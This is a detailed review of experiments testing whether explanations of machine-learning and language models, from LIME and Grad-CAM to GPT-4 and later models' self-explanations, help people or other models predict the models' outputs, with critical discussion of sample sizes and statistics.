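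Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added three kinds of explanation. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves. The second highlighted the parts of the image and the words in the question that the network weighted most heavily. The third, Grad-CAM, used the network's internal signals to mark the image regions that contributed to its answer. None of them significantly changed workers' scores, whether workers saw them while learning, during the test or both. In some conditions, workers saw explanations of the items they had to predict, but any leakage would have raised their scores, so it cannot account for the lack of improvement.

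Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict the model's failures, and their results suggest that the explanations failed for different reasons. A classifier given the model's confidence in its top five answers was right 61 per cent of the time. Always predicting that the model would be correct scored 58 per cent, so the bar chart probably contained little that anybody could use. A classifier given the question and the Grad-CAM map scored 73 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for one given the question and the image. The maps therefore seem to contain information about failures that the workers did not extract. The comparison with people is loose because the classifiers learned from far more than 50 examples, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn against using it to rank people and machines. They also report that they easily saw patterns in the explanations that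 were not there when they tried the tasks themselves.

### Five methods on reviews and records

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates for in-person tests, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations used probabilities. They trained the students, paid them $15 an hour and excluded three for low screening scores or for finishing suspiciously fast. Ten students took a second test with new data and a new method. The analysis covers 39 tests and 2,166 responses, 1,103 from forward tests and 1,063 from counterfactual tests.

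One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with about 81 per cent accuracy. Another used records about people to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, with about 83 per cent accuracy. The five explanation methods were LIME, Anchor, prototypes, decision boundary and Composite. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input, ending when the model's output changes. Composite combines the other four methods. The prototype method is itself a network, so a good result for it is not evidence that researchers can explain an existing network in this way.

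Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 63 per cent of the outputs for reviews and 71 per cent for records. The table gives the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with p-values in brackets.

| Method | Reviews | Records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (0.83) | **+11.3 (0.014)** | +5.7 (0.20) | +5.3 (0.31) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (0.70) | +5.0 (0.23) | +0.9 (0.87) | +5.7 (0.14) |
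| Prototypes | +3.7 (0.42) | +1.7 (0.71) | −2.6 (0.57) | **+9.5 (0.032)** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (0.76) | +5.3 (0.27) | −0.9 (0.88) | +2.5 (0.67) |
| Composite | +3.8 (0.49) | +0.3 (0.95) | −2.1 (0.62) | +7.4 (0.12) |

Each response counts twice, because the columns for reviews and records each combine the forward and counterfactual tests, and the columns for the two tests each combine both kinds of data. Of the 20 changes, only LIME's gain of 11.25 points on records and the prototype method's gain of 9.53 points on counterfactual tests are significant. In the forward test, no method made a significant difference, and accuracy fell slightly after three of the five types of explanation.

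LIME may have done better on records because every record has the same few features. A student who learns that a feature counts heavily in one person's record may be able to apply that to the next person, but most of the words in one review sentence do not appear in the next. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input, as in the counterfactual test.

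One of their counterfactual items shows how an explanation can help people predict a model's output. The model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The changed version replaced "Pretty much sucks" with "Mostly just bothers" and "has" with "looks". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which had not changed. Its only notable negative weight went to "sucks", which was replaced with a word of similar meaning. A reader could infer that the output would stay positive, and it did. Students who used LIME or prototypes gave five correct answers out of six with the explanation and three out of six without it.

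### What two significant results in twenty are worth

If no method had any effect and the 20 comparisons were independent, on average one would still be significant by luck. The probability of two or more would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.26

The 26 per cent figure is only a rough guide, because the same responses appear in two columns and so the comparisons are not independent. Hase and Bansal do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. If we multiply their p-values by 20, as Slack and colleagues multiplied theirs by 28, LIME's becomes 0.28 and the prototype method's becomes 0.64. This correction is strict when tests overlap, but neither result would be significant even if we multiplied by ten.

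The small number of people is another reason for caution. The 39 tests were spread over ten combinations of method and data, so each combination averaged about four people, and some had only three. A few students who happened to be good at reading LIME's weights could produce a gain of 11 points. Hase and Bansal's statistical method allows for differences between people, but three or four people are too few to estimate how much people in general differ. The 95 per cent interval for LIME's gain on records runs from about 2 to 20 points.

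The same lack of precision makes the other 18 results inconclusive. For LIME in the forward test, the interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15, so the test could not rule out a large benefit. If explanations raised people's accuracy in predicting a model's outputs from 65 to 70 per cent, a study comparing two separate groups would need about 1,400 predictions from each for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, and more if some people are consistently better than others. Each entry in the table is based on 179 to 320 responses. Hase and Bansal compared the same people before and after explanations, which makes a test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a gain of 5 points reliably. They advise readers to treat the results cautiously and say that some of the methods may help in ways they could not measure.

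The study is therefore weak evidence both that LIME and prototypes help and that the other methods do not. Its clearest result is that no method produced a large improvement across both kinds of data and both tests.

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite and LIME received the highest ratings in both domains, although Composite raised accuracy on records by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, they compared each explanation's rating with whether the student then predicted correctly. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, and the range for records was almost the same. Both ranges include zero, so there is no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, though a small connection is possible. Researchers who only ask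 people whether they like an explanation may learn little beyond how plausible it seems.

### When highlighting helps

The experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* were larger and produced clearer gains. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks, with around 30 in each condition. They criticized Hase and Bansal for showing people the true labels and for always putting the round without explanations first, and they assigned each person to only one condition. One group learned from images and the model's outputs. Six others also saw highlights, each from a different feature attribution method. A control group saw highlights of visually striking regions, which did not depend on the model. Everyone completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five examples and were then tested on seven new images without highlights,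 and they could look back at the examples during the test.

In the first task, people predicted the outputs of a network that classified animals as huskies or wolves. The researchers had trained it on images that led it to judge by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. People who saw no highlights correctly predicted 56, 66 and 63 per cent of its outputs in the three rounds, while those who saw Grad-CAM highlights correctly predicted 78, 86 and 84 per cent. Two other methods also produced statistically significant gains after correction for multiple comparisons.

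The second task used leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. Accuracy without highlights rose from 70 to 79 per cent. Three methods helped significantly, but the improvements were smaller than for huskies and wolves. The simplest method did best, though it had been one of the least useful in that earlier task. In the third task the network had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and the researchers chose images so that half of its answers were wrong. No method improved people's predictions.

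The network that judged huskies and wolves by their background followed one simple rule, which highlights on the snow revealed. Once people noticed the rule, they could apply it to any new image. The task favoured highlights because the researchers had built in a pattern for people to find. In the fox task, highlights might mark the ears in both species without showing people whether the ears' shape, size or colour mattered. A participant in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment similarly complained that the model could look at the right spot and still answer wrongly.

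To test this idea, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Highlights helped less when the regions were more similar, and for the fox images similarity was high with every method. This fits the idea that people need to know what feature matters as well as where it is. However, the study had only three tasks, which differed in other ways, including the network and how visible its rule was, so the correlation does not establish that similarity was the cause.

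The researchers also compared usefulness with Deletion, a common measure of faithfulness that removes the pixels a method ranks as most important and records how far the network's score for its answer falls. Methods that did well on Deletion were not more useful to people and, if anything, were slightly less useful. Deletion checks only whether the network relies on the highlighted pixels, and an accurate map of these may be too scattered for people to find a rule in it. The result therefore does not mean that false explanations help people.

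Irrelevant highlights lowered accuracy slightly on the husky and fox tasks and raised it slightly on the leaves. The gains from real highlights on huskies and wolves were therefore not simply due to people paying more attention to marked images. Researchers could not have ruled this out by comparing real highlights only with no explanations.

### Predicting an output and changing it

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people far more contact with the task model. Their 173 participants worked with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One model was linear and the other was BERT, a neural language model. People classify such reviews correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 90 per cent for the models, so participants could not predict the outputs by relying on their own judgement. Each session lasted about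 90 minutes and included 20 training reviews and ten test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that people had less to remember.

For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its answer without changing what the review said about the hotel, for instance by replacing "My husband and I" with "We". The model's output and confidence updated as they typed. During training, some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the output. Participants made about 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's response to around 225 different texts.

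Even so, explanations did not significantly improve participants' guesses. For the linear model, people who saw no highlights guessed 53.1 per cent of outputs correctly, and people who saw the model's own word weights guessed 54.5 per cent. For BERT, the control group scored 57.1 per cent, and groups with four types of explanation scored between 55.7 and 60.5 per cent. Participants guessed before they saw the highlights for each review, so the scores measure only what they had learned from earlier reviews.

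The result for the linear model is the most striking because the explanation was exact, and people could predict Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' linear model well when it had two features. The hotel model had a weight for every word in its vocabulary, and people saw only the weights of the words in each review. The result agrees with Lipton's warning about linear models with many inputs.

The editing task did reveal differences between the explanations. The most useful explanation for BERT came from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT's outputs on about 13,700 other reviews. They highlighted words by their weights in this model and listed the 20 words most strongly associated with each class. In the test phase, participants no longer had the highlights or the list, but those who had seen them earlier lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average,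 compared with 9.2 for the control group. They also reversed its output on 32 per cent of reviews, compared with 12 per cent. LIME and integrated gradients, which both score the words of a single review, gave no significant advantage in the test phase. When the model being explained was itself linear, word weights raised the average reduction in confidence from 5.9 to 8.9 points. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but the 95 per cent interval from their main statistical model just includes zero.

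The group with the list of words guessed only 55.7 per cent of BERT's outputs, slightly fewer than the control group, although it was much the best at changing them. A linear model shows how this is possible. Its score for a review is

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where b is a constant, each x measures how prominent a word is in the review and each w is that word's weight. Suppose the model answers "fake" when the score is above zero. To predict the answer, a person needs to know whether the whole sum is positive. To push the answer towards "genuine", they need only find one word with a large positive weight and remove it. Participants could therefore learn that "My" made a review look fake and use this repeatedly, while still having little idea how the model would classify the next review.

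Arora and colleagues conclude that researchers should use editing tasks as well as simulation, because guessing accuracy did not distinguish the explanations. Their result also fits the view that understanding is the ability to answer "what if?" questions, since participants who could change the output had learned something about what it depended on. But participants saw the model's confidence after every edit, so some of their success came from trial and error, and only the difference from the control group is evidence that an explanation helped.

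When the explanation is the model's own arithmetic, as with the hotel model's word weights or the eight coefficients for apartment prices, people's failure to predict the model cannot mean that the explanation is false. For LIME or Grad-CAM, the same failure could mean that the method misdescribes the network, that people could not turn the description into a rule, or that the test was too small to detect a gain, and a forward test alone cannot tell which. An improvement is more informative if the test items are new and a control group sees irrelevant explanations, because people must then have learned something that holds beyond the examples. They may still not have learned the network's reasons, since the rule "snow means wolf" would predict equally well if the network were responding to the brightness of the snow.

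## Counterfactual simulation experiments with people

In the example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, and readers predict its answer about another bird. Penguins make a better test than sparrows. Without the explanation, most people would expect the model to answer that sparrows can fly and penguins can't, so the explanation reverses only their prediction about penguins. If the model does answer that penguins can fly, readers have learned something from the explanation that they could not have guessed from their own knowledge of birds. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled them.

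Questions about a changed input are harder and more informative than questions about the input that was explained, because readers can't copy the model's original answer and have to work out what it depended on. Hase and Bansal found a significant gain on such questions for only one of their five explanation methods, but the models they explained were small classifiers. Later experiments used language models, which explain their answers in words.

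### Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on two tasks. StrategyQA contains yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether the square of hydrogen's atomic number exceeds the number of Spice Girls. In the Stanford Human Preference dataset, the model reads a post and two replies and chooses the more helpful reply. Developers use such judgements to train other language models, so a hidden bias in them could spread to those models.

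The models explained their answers in two ways. In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning and then answers. In a post-hoc explanation, it answers first and then justifies the answer. Chen and colleagues expected chains of thought to be more precise, because the reasoning is already part of the model's input when it answers.

Language models wrote ten altered questions for each explanation on the factual task and six for each on the preference task. Three online workers judged each question, after passing a test by answering at least 9 of 11 questions correctly. They had to go by what the explanation implied, even where it was false. In an example from the instructions for a machine reader, a model says that an elephant weighs about one pound and so could not easily defeat a macaque. The reader should predict that this model will also deny that an elephant can defeat a tiger.

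The table shows the precision of the explanations as a percentage, counting only the questions for which they implied an answer. People read the factual explanations, and GPT-4 read the preference explanations instead of people.

| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, after the fact | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
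| Preferences | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Chen and colleagues consider a precision of about 80 per cent on the factual questions low, because each question has only two possible answers. Neither type of explanation did clearly better. Averaged over the two models, after-the-fact explanations scored about one point higher on factual questions and about one point lower on preferences. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's by 5.5 points on factual questions and 6.5 on preferences, but the models differ in too many ways to conclude that size was the reason.

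Explanations were more precise on the preference task, although the models did worse on it (67 per cent correct, against 76 per cent on factual questions). Chen and colleagues suggest that precision depends on how complex the model's decision process is, not on how hard the task is. But the two tasks also had different readers. Chen and colleagues justified using GPT-4 as a reader by showing that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On the preference task, people agreed little, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, compared with 0.50 on the factual questions (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4 could match that level of agreement without being a reliable reader, so the comparison between the tasks is weak.

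Chen and colleagues also measured the precision of people's explanations. Annotators answered factual questions, explained their answers, and then answered altered versions of the questions. Their explanations had a precision of 91.5 per cent, compared with 82.8 per cent for GPT-4's explanations of the same questions. This suggests that 80 per cent is not the ceiling, but part of the difference may not come from the explanations. Readers could use common sense to fill gaps, and people share more of it with each other than with GPT-4. Even without the explanations, readers would probably have predicted other people's answers better than GPT-4's.

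### Convincing explanations and precise ones

In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. This coherent explanation implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, GPT-4 answers that it is not. A reader who judged the explanation only by its facts and logic would have had no reason to expect this.

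To find out whether this was typical, Chen and colleagues asked people to rate the plausibility of four explanations for each question, one from each combination of model and explanation type. They then calculated whether the more plausible of the four were also more precise. The average correlation was only 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the formula, where 1 would mean a perfect match. They concluded that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more useful for prediction.

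They argue that noisy ratings can't account for the result, because different people's plausibility ratings of the same explanations correlated at about 0.38. But the precision scores were noisy too, because each explanation's score on the factual task depended on only about six usable questions. If an explanation's true precision is 80 per cent, its score on six questions will typically be off by about 16 points, more than twice the largest difference between the four types in the table. Noise this large can hide a moderate correlation. An earlier version of the paper also claimed to rule out noise in the precision scores, but the published version does not. The result is good evidence that plausibility is not a strong guide to precision, and weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. Similarly, the ratings from Hase and Bansal's students did not predict whether an explanation had helped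 them.

### Predictions before and after the explanation

Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the models without explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added this comparison. Hong and Roth took 50 StrategyQA questions that GPT-4 had answered and made seven altered versions of each. The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom often used language models. In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer to it and an altered question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered question and wrote a short reason. In the second phase, they did the same with GPT-4's explanation in view. They always had to choose "yes" or "no", even when guessing.

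Three of the seven versions came from language models that Hong and Roth asked to write a follow-up question. The other four followed fixed recipes based on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation:

- **Reversed assumption:** "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about what would happen if France had a president instead.
- **Substituted word:** "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"
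- **Changed quantity:** "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- **Added facts:** "Is this animal a good pet?" becomes a question about an animal that is a large wild tiger.

| Altered question | Model's answer changed | Correct before explanation | Correct after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 52.5% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 51.7% | 58% | 58% |
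| Reversed assumption | 53.4% | 36% | 40% |
| Substituted word | 40.1% | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | 39.7% | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | 34.9% | 76% | 82% |
| All | – | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall accuracy rose by two points, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The human data are too limited to support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently help people as well as machines. If all the predictions were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about five points either way. The true margin may be smaller, because the same people answered the same questions twice. But the round without explanations always came first, as in Hase and Bansal's study, so people also had a second chance to think about each question when they saw the explanations.

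Participants became much more confident in their predictions after reading the explanations, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38, but their predictions were hardly more accurate. This could matter in practice because people who are wrongly confident about what a model will do may be less likely to check its answers.

The reasons people wrote for their predictions suggest when explanations help. Participants did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that provides school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about who is guaranteed lunch. When the altered question was almost a paraphrase of the original, participants had usually predicted correctly already, so the explanation could add little. Other explanations misled participants.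 One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations and do not say how common each kind was.

An explanation that gives several reasons may not help people predict a model's answer to an altered question that removes only some of them. GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, because they have the wrong shape and weight, are meant as awards, and would be damaged. The altered question was whether Oscars modified to match the pins' size, shape and weight could replace the pins. The explanation leaves open whether the wrong shape and weight were decisive or the other reasons would have been enough, so people could use it to predict either answer.

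### How the altered questions affect the result

Participants' accuracy before they saw any explanation ranged from 36 to 82 per cent across question types, a much larger difference than the explanations made. Accuracy tended to be higher on types where the model's answer changed less often, which Hong and Roth measured in a separate automatic analysis. A participant who always repeated the model's first answer would do well on questions with added facts, where the answer stayed the same about 65 per cent of the time, but would be right less than half the time on questions with a reversed assumption.

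Many participants reused the first answer when they had no explanation. Hong and Roth's guidelines also suggested expecting the opposite answer when the altered question reversed a condition. That approach can also fail, since the model changed its answer on only about half of the questions with a reversed assumption. Participants scored 36 per cent on these questions, which may be because they reversed the answer too often or repeated it too often. The accuracy figures do not show which.

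How the questions are written also matters. Hong and Roth adapted Chen and colleagues' method, but their question-writing model saw only the original question and the yes/no answer, not the explanation. Its questions might therefore be about things the explanation never mentions, which may be why explanations had almost no effect on people's accuracy on the model-written questions. Chen and colleagues' method gives explanations a better chance to help, while Hong and Roth's is closer to a user asking whatever comes to mind.

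Chen and colleagues recommend that users and developers decide which questions matter to them. A hospital might care whether an explanation lets people predict the model's advice when a patient's age changes, and care much less whether it lets them predict the model's response to an odd hypothetical.

### Machine judges and unanswered questions

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions, with a much larger set of questions and with explanations from three models. The explanations seemed to help these judges far more than they helped people. On average, GPT-3.5, the weaker judge, improved by about 0.30, and GPT-4.1, the stronger, by about 0.15. As in Chen and colleagues' study, chains of thought were no better than after-the-fact explanations (0.302 against 0.315 for GPT-3.5, and 0.149 against 0.156 for GPT-4.1).

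Hong and Roth attribute the difference between the judges to the stronger one having less room to improve, because it already predicted better without explanations. On questions with added facts, for example, it averaged 0.627 before seeing an explanation, compared with 0.405 for the weaker judge. Adding facts was therefore the least useful way to test explanations with the stronger judge, although it produced the largest gain among people.

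The scoring rule also inflates the judges' gains in comparison with people's. A judge could decline to predict, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong prediction, whereas people had to guess and would be right about half the time by luck. The effect is clear for GPT-4's chains of thought and the altered questions that GPT-4 wrote:

| GPT-4.1 as judge | Before explanation | After explanation | Gain |
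|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it tried to answer | 76.8% | 91.9% | 15.1 |
| Correct, out of all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% | 14.9 |
| Correct, if it had guessed the rest and got half right | 77.6% | 85.0% | 7.4 |
| Correct, out of the questions it tried | 86.0% | 88.1% | 2.1 |

So about half of the gain on these questions comes from the judge answering more often. A few of the other printed results can't be right, because they list more correct predictions than the judge made in total, so Hong and Roth's averages are probably only approximate.

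The judges' predictions also matched people's poorly. On questions both had answered, they agreed only about 60 per cent of the time in each phase, where chance would give about 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found agreement between GPT-4 and people. One possible reason is that the readers in Chen's study had passed a test and reported only what the explanation implied, whereas Hong and Roth's participants had to guess when they had no idea.

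Hong and Roth examined whether the judges merely repeated the model's first answer. After reading GPT-4's explanations, the stronger judge did this less often on all seven types of question, by 2 to 10 percentage points. When the first answer was factually wrong, the drop on the model-written questions was 20 to 30 points. Hong and Roth see this as a correction, but it improves the prediction only if the model also changes its answer. A model that wrongly believes that omnivores can use chopsticks may well make the same mistake about pigs, and a good predictor should then repeat the mistake.

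### What precision means without a baseline

The last row of the table for GPT-4.1 is close to Chen and colleagues' precision, because it counts only the questions the judge tried to answer. The judge was right on 88 per cent of the questions it tried after seeing the explanation, and on 86 per cent when it had seen only the original question and answer. A researcher who had measured only the first figure might have credited it to the explanation. The explanation mainly helped the judge answer more questions, which precision does not measure.

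This shows that a precision score of 80 per cent is compatible with a large benefit from explanations, a small one or none. Chen and colleagues' readers might still have scored lower without explanations, since they were people and worked with different questions. Chen and colleagues' check with forced justifications of rejected answers shows that a bad explanation can do a great deal of harm. To measure how much an ordinary explanation helps, researchers also need the readers' score without it, as in Mayne and colleagues' normalized gain.

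The same gap affects comparisons between explanation types. Chain-of-thought and after-the-fact explanations may have similar precision because both are informative or because readers hardly needed either. Hong and Roth's comparison is more useful because it found similar gains for both.

### Summaries and medical advice

Yes/no questions make prediction easy to score, but people mostly use language models to write text, and nobody could predict a whole summary word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore broke each explanation into small units. For example, an explanation that a summary should include the key event and quotations has two units. A new article can be used to test the explanation if it contains both, and precision is the share of the units that appear in the model's summary of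 that article.

They compared news summaries with answers to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website. Six student annotators, three for each task, checked the units by hand for explanations by GPT-4 Turbo:

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the fact | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
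| Medical advice | After the fact | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger automatic evaluation of three models found the same difference between tasks. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on skill-based tasks, where they apply a general procedure to any text, than on knowledge-based tasks, where the answer depends on facts the model has learned. They illustrate the difficulty of knowledge-based tasks with a user who reports chest pain during exercise. The model might recommend a longer warm-up, but if the user adds that they recently started a high-caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it. The explanation of the first answer still fits the user's symptoms but no longer predicts the advice. Similarly, in Hempel's penicillin example, learning that the infection is resistant overturns the expectation of recovery.

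There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Limpijankit and colleagues told the models to explain summaries in abstract terms, without naming any detail of the article, but to explain medical advice by the patient's details, so some of the difference in generality comes from the instructions. The study also has no condition without explanations. Almost anyone would expect a news summary to mention the key event, so a high score on that unit is weak evidence that the explanation helped. Medical advice is harder to guess in advance, so an explanation with a precision of 0.51 might improve a reader's predictions more than one with a precision of 0.89.

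The medical results also depend on less reliable materials. Annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo had broken down 96 per cent of the summary explanations correctly, but only 57 per cent of the medical ones. Nearly all of the new articles were usable, compared with 52 of the 90 new medical questions. But when Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its original explanation and made it follow that explanation on the new inputs, precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the low medical scores reflect the model's failure to follow its explanations, though this check can't rule out that errors in the breakdown also lowered the scores.

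### Can readers follow a chain of thought?

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth found that chains of thought had a clear advantage over justifications written afterwards, though a chain of thought should help people more if it shows how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of the reasoning mattered. They used 15 simple maths problems and two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the removed one.

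Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 multiple-choice questions about a model's reasoning. For each question, they saw the reasoning up to a target sentence, and what the target would change to if one of four earlier sentences were removed. They had to pick which of the four it was. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only about 40 per cent of the time.

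In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, since it contains the number. The correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. The number was still available to the model in the original question, but without the remark its output began with a plan for what to work out.

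Levy and colleagues infer that people should not take reasoning texts at face value. Their test is strict, however, because it concerns the next sentence rather than the final answer. The models solved all of these problems correctly, and a model that states the facts in a different order may still reach the answer in the same way. A reader may therefore fail to predict the order but understand why the model concluded that the man runs 540 metres a week. The experiment is better evidence that people misjudge how one sentence leads to the next than that they would mispredict the model's answer to a changed problem.

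## Experiments in which language models do the predicting

Tests with people are slow and expensive. Arora and colleagues' experiment took roughly 260 hours of participants' time, and a study needs well over a thousand predictions per group to detect a gain of 5 points reliably. A language model can make these predictions cheaply, so researchers can compare many explanation methods and repeat the test when a new model appears. But a gain then shows only that the explanations contain information another language model can use.

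### An early test without a winner

Mills and colleagues designed ALMANACS in 2023 to run without human participants. Two language models, small even for the time, answered yes/no questions on twelve topics related to safety, such as ethical reasoning. GPT-4 saw examples of one model's answers with explanations, then estimated how likely that model was to answer "yes" to a new question.

Mills and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation:

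- the model's own reasons, in words
- similar questions that the model had answered differently
- attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each word
- integrated gradients, which Arora and colleagues also tested

Averaged over all topics, none of the four explanation methods beat the control without explanations. GPT-4 did use an explanation that Mills and colleagues knew to be correct, so GPT-4 was probably not the only cause of the failure. But people and models may struggle to make predictions from a list of word scores, even accurate ones. The result also dates from when task models explained themselves much less well than they do now.

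### Eighteen models explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues ran a far larger test in January 2026 and got much better results. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets describe people by a fixed set of features, and the task model must determine whether a patient has diabetes or heart disease, whether breast cancer will return, whether an employee will soon resign, whether someone earns over $50,000, or whether a bank customer will open a deposit account. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

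The 18 task models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a question, wrote a detailed assessment and listed the factors that had mattered most. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar question, with and without this explanation.

The task models were often wrong about the facts. Gemma 3 27B matched the recorded outcomes about half the time and Claude Opus 4.5 about two thirds of the time, so a predictor could not do well just by working out the right answer.

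| Task model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 36% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28% | 6.4% |
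| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 31% | 5.8% |

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 points for the smallest Qwen model to 10.8 for Gemma 3 4B, and the normalized gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

Larger models did not always explain themselves better. The normalized gain rose steadily with size among the six Qwen models, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (28 against 34 per cent). Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the short explanation written for the user helped predictors more than the full chain of thought. The chains averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so predictors may have had trouble finding the important parts of a chain.

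### What the gain consists of

Some of the improvement came from fewer false predictions that the task model would change its answer. When it gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases without an explanation and in 12 to 20 per cent with one. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit of explanations. However, any good argument for the first answer could have led a predictor to expect the same answer again, even if the argument had nothing to do with how the model decided.

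The test that swapped in other models' explanations is a partial check on this. The substitutes, all from other model families, produced most of the gain:

| Family explained | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

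The substitutes kept 88 to 95 per cent of the gain. The models' own explanations did better in every family, too consistently to be chance, but only by about half a point to just over one point of ordinary accuracy.

The extra information can be which facts a model gives as its main reasons. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, both predicted that a certain saleswoman would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation gave her very short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Sonnet's emphasized her low salary and junior position, given her age and education. In the changed question, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they read the explanation from the model they were predicting, and both wrong when they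 read the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma models, which do not reason at length before answering, so it cannot come only from a model's access to its own written reasoning. But a model that gives great weight to an employee's time at the company will probably do so whenever it writes about employees, including in an explanation. The explanation would then help predict the model's other answers even if the model had not inspected its own workings.

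### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the task model. If each predictor were wrong 19 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be wrong in only about one case in 4,000. The mistakes therefore had common causes, but the explanation was not always one of them, because the count includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong without it too.

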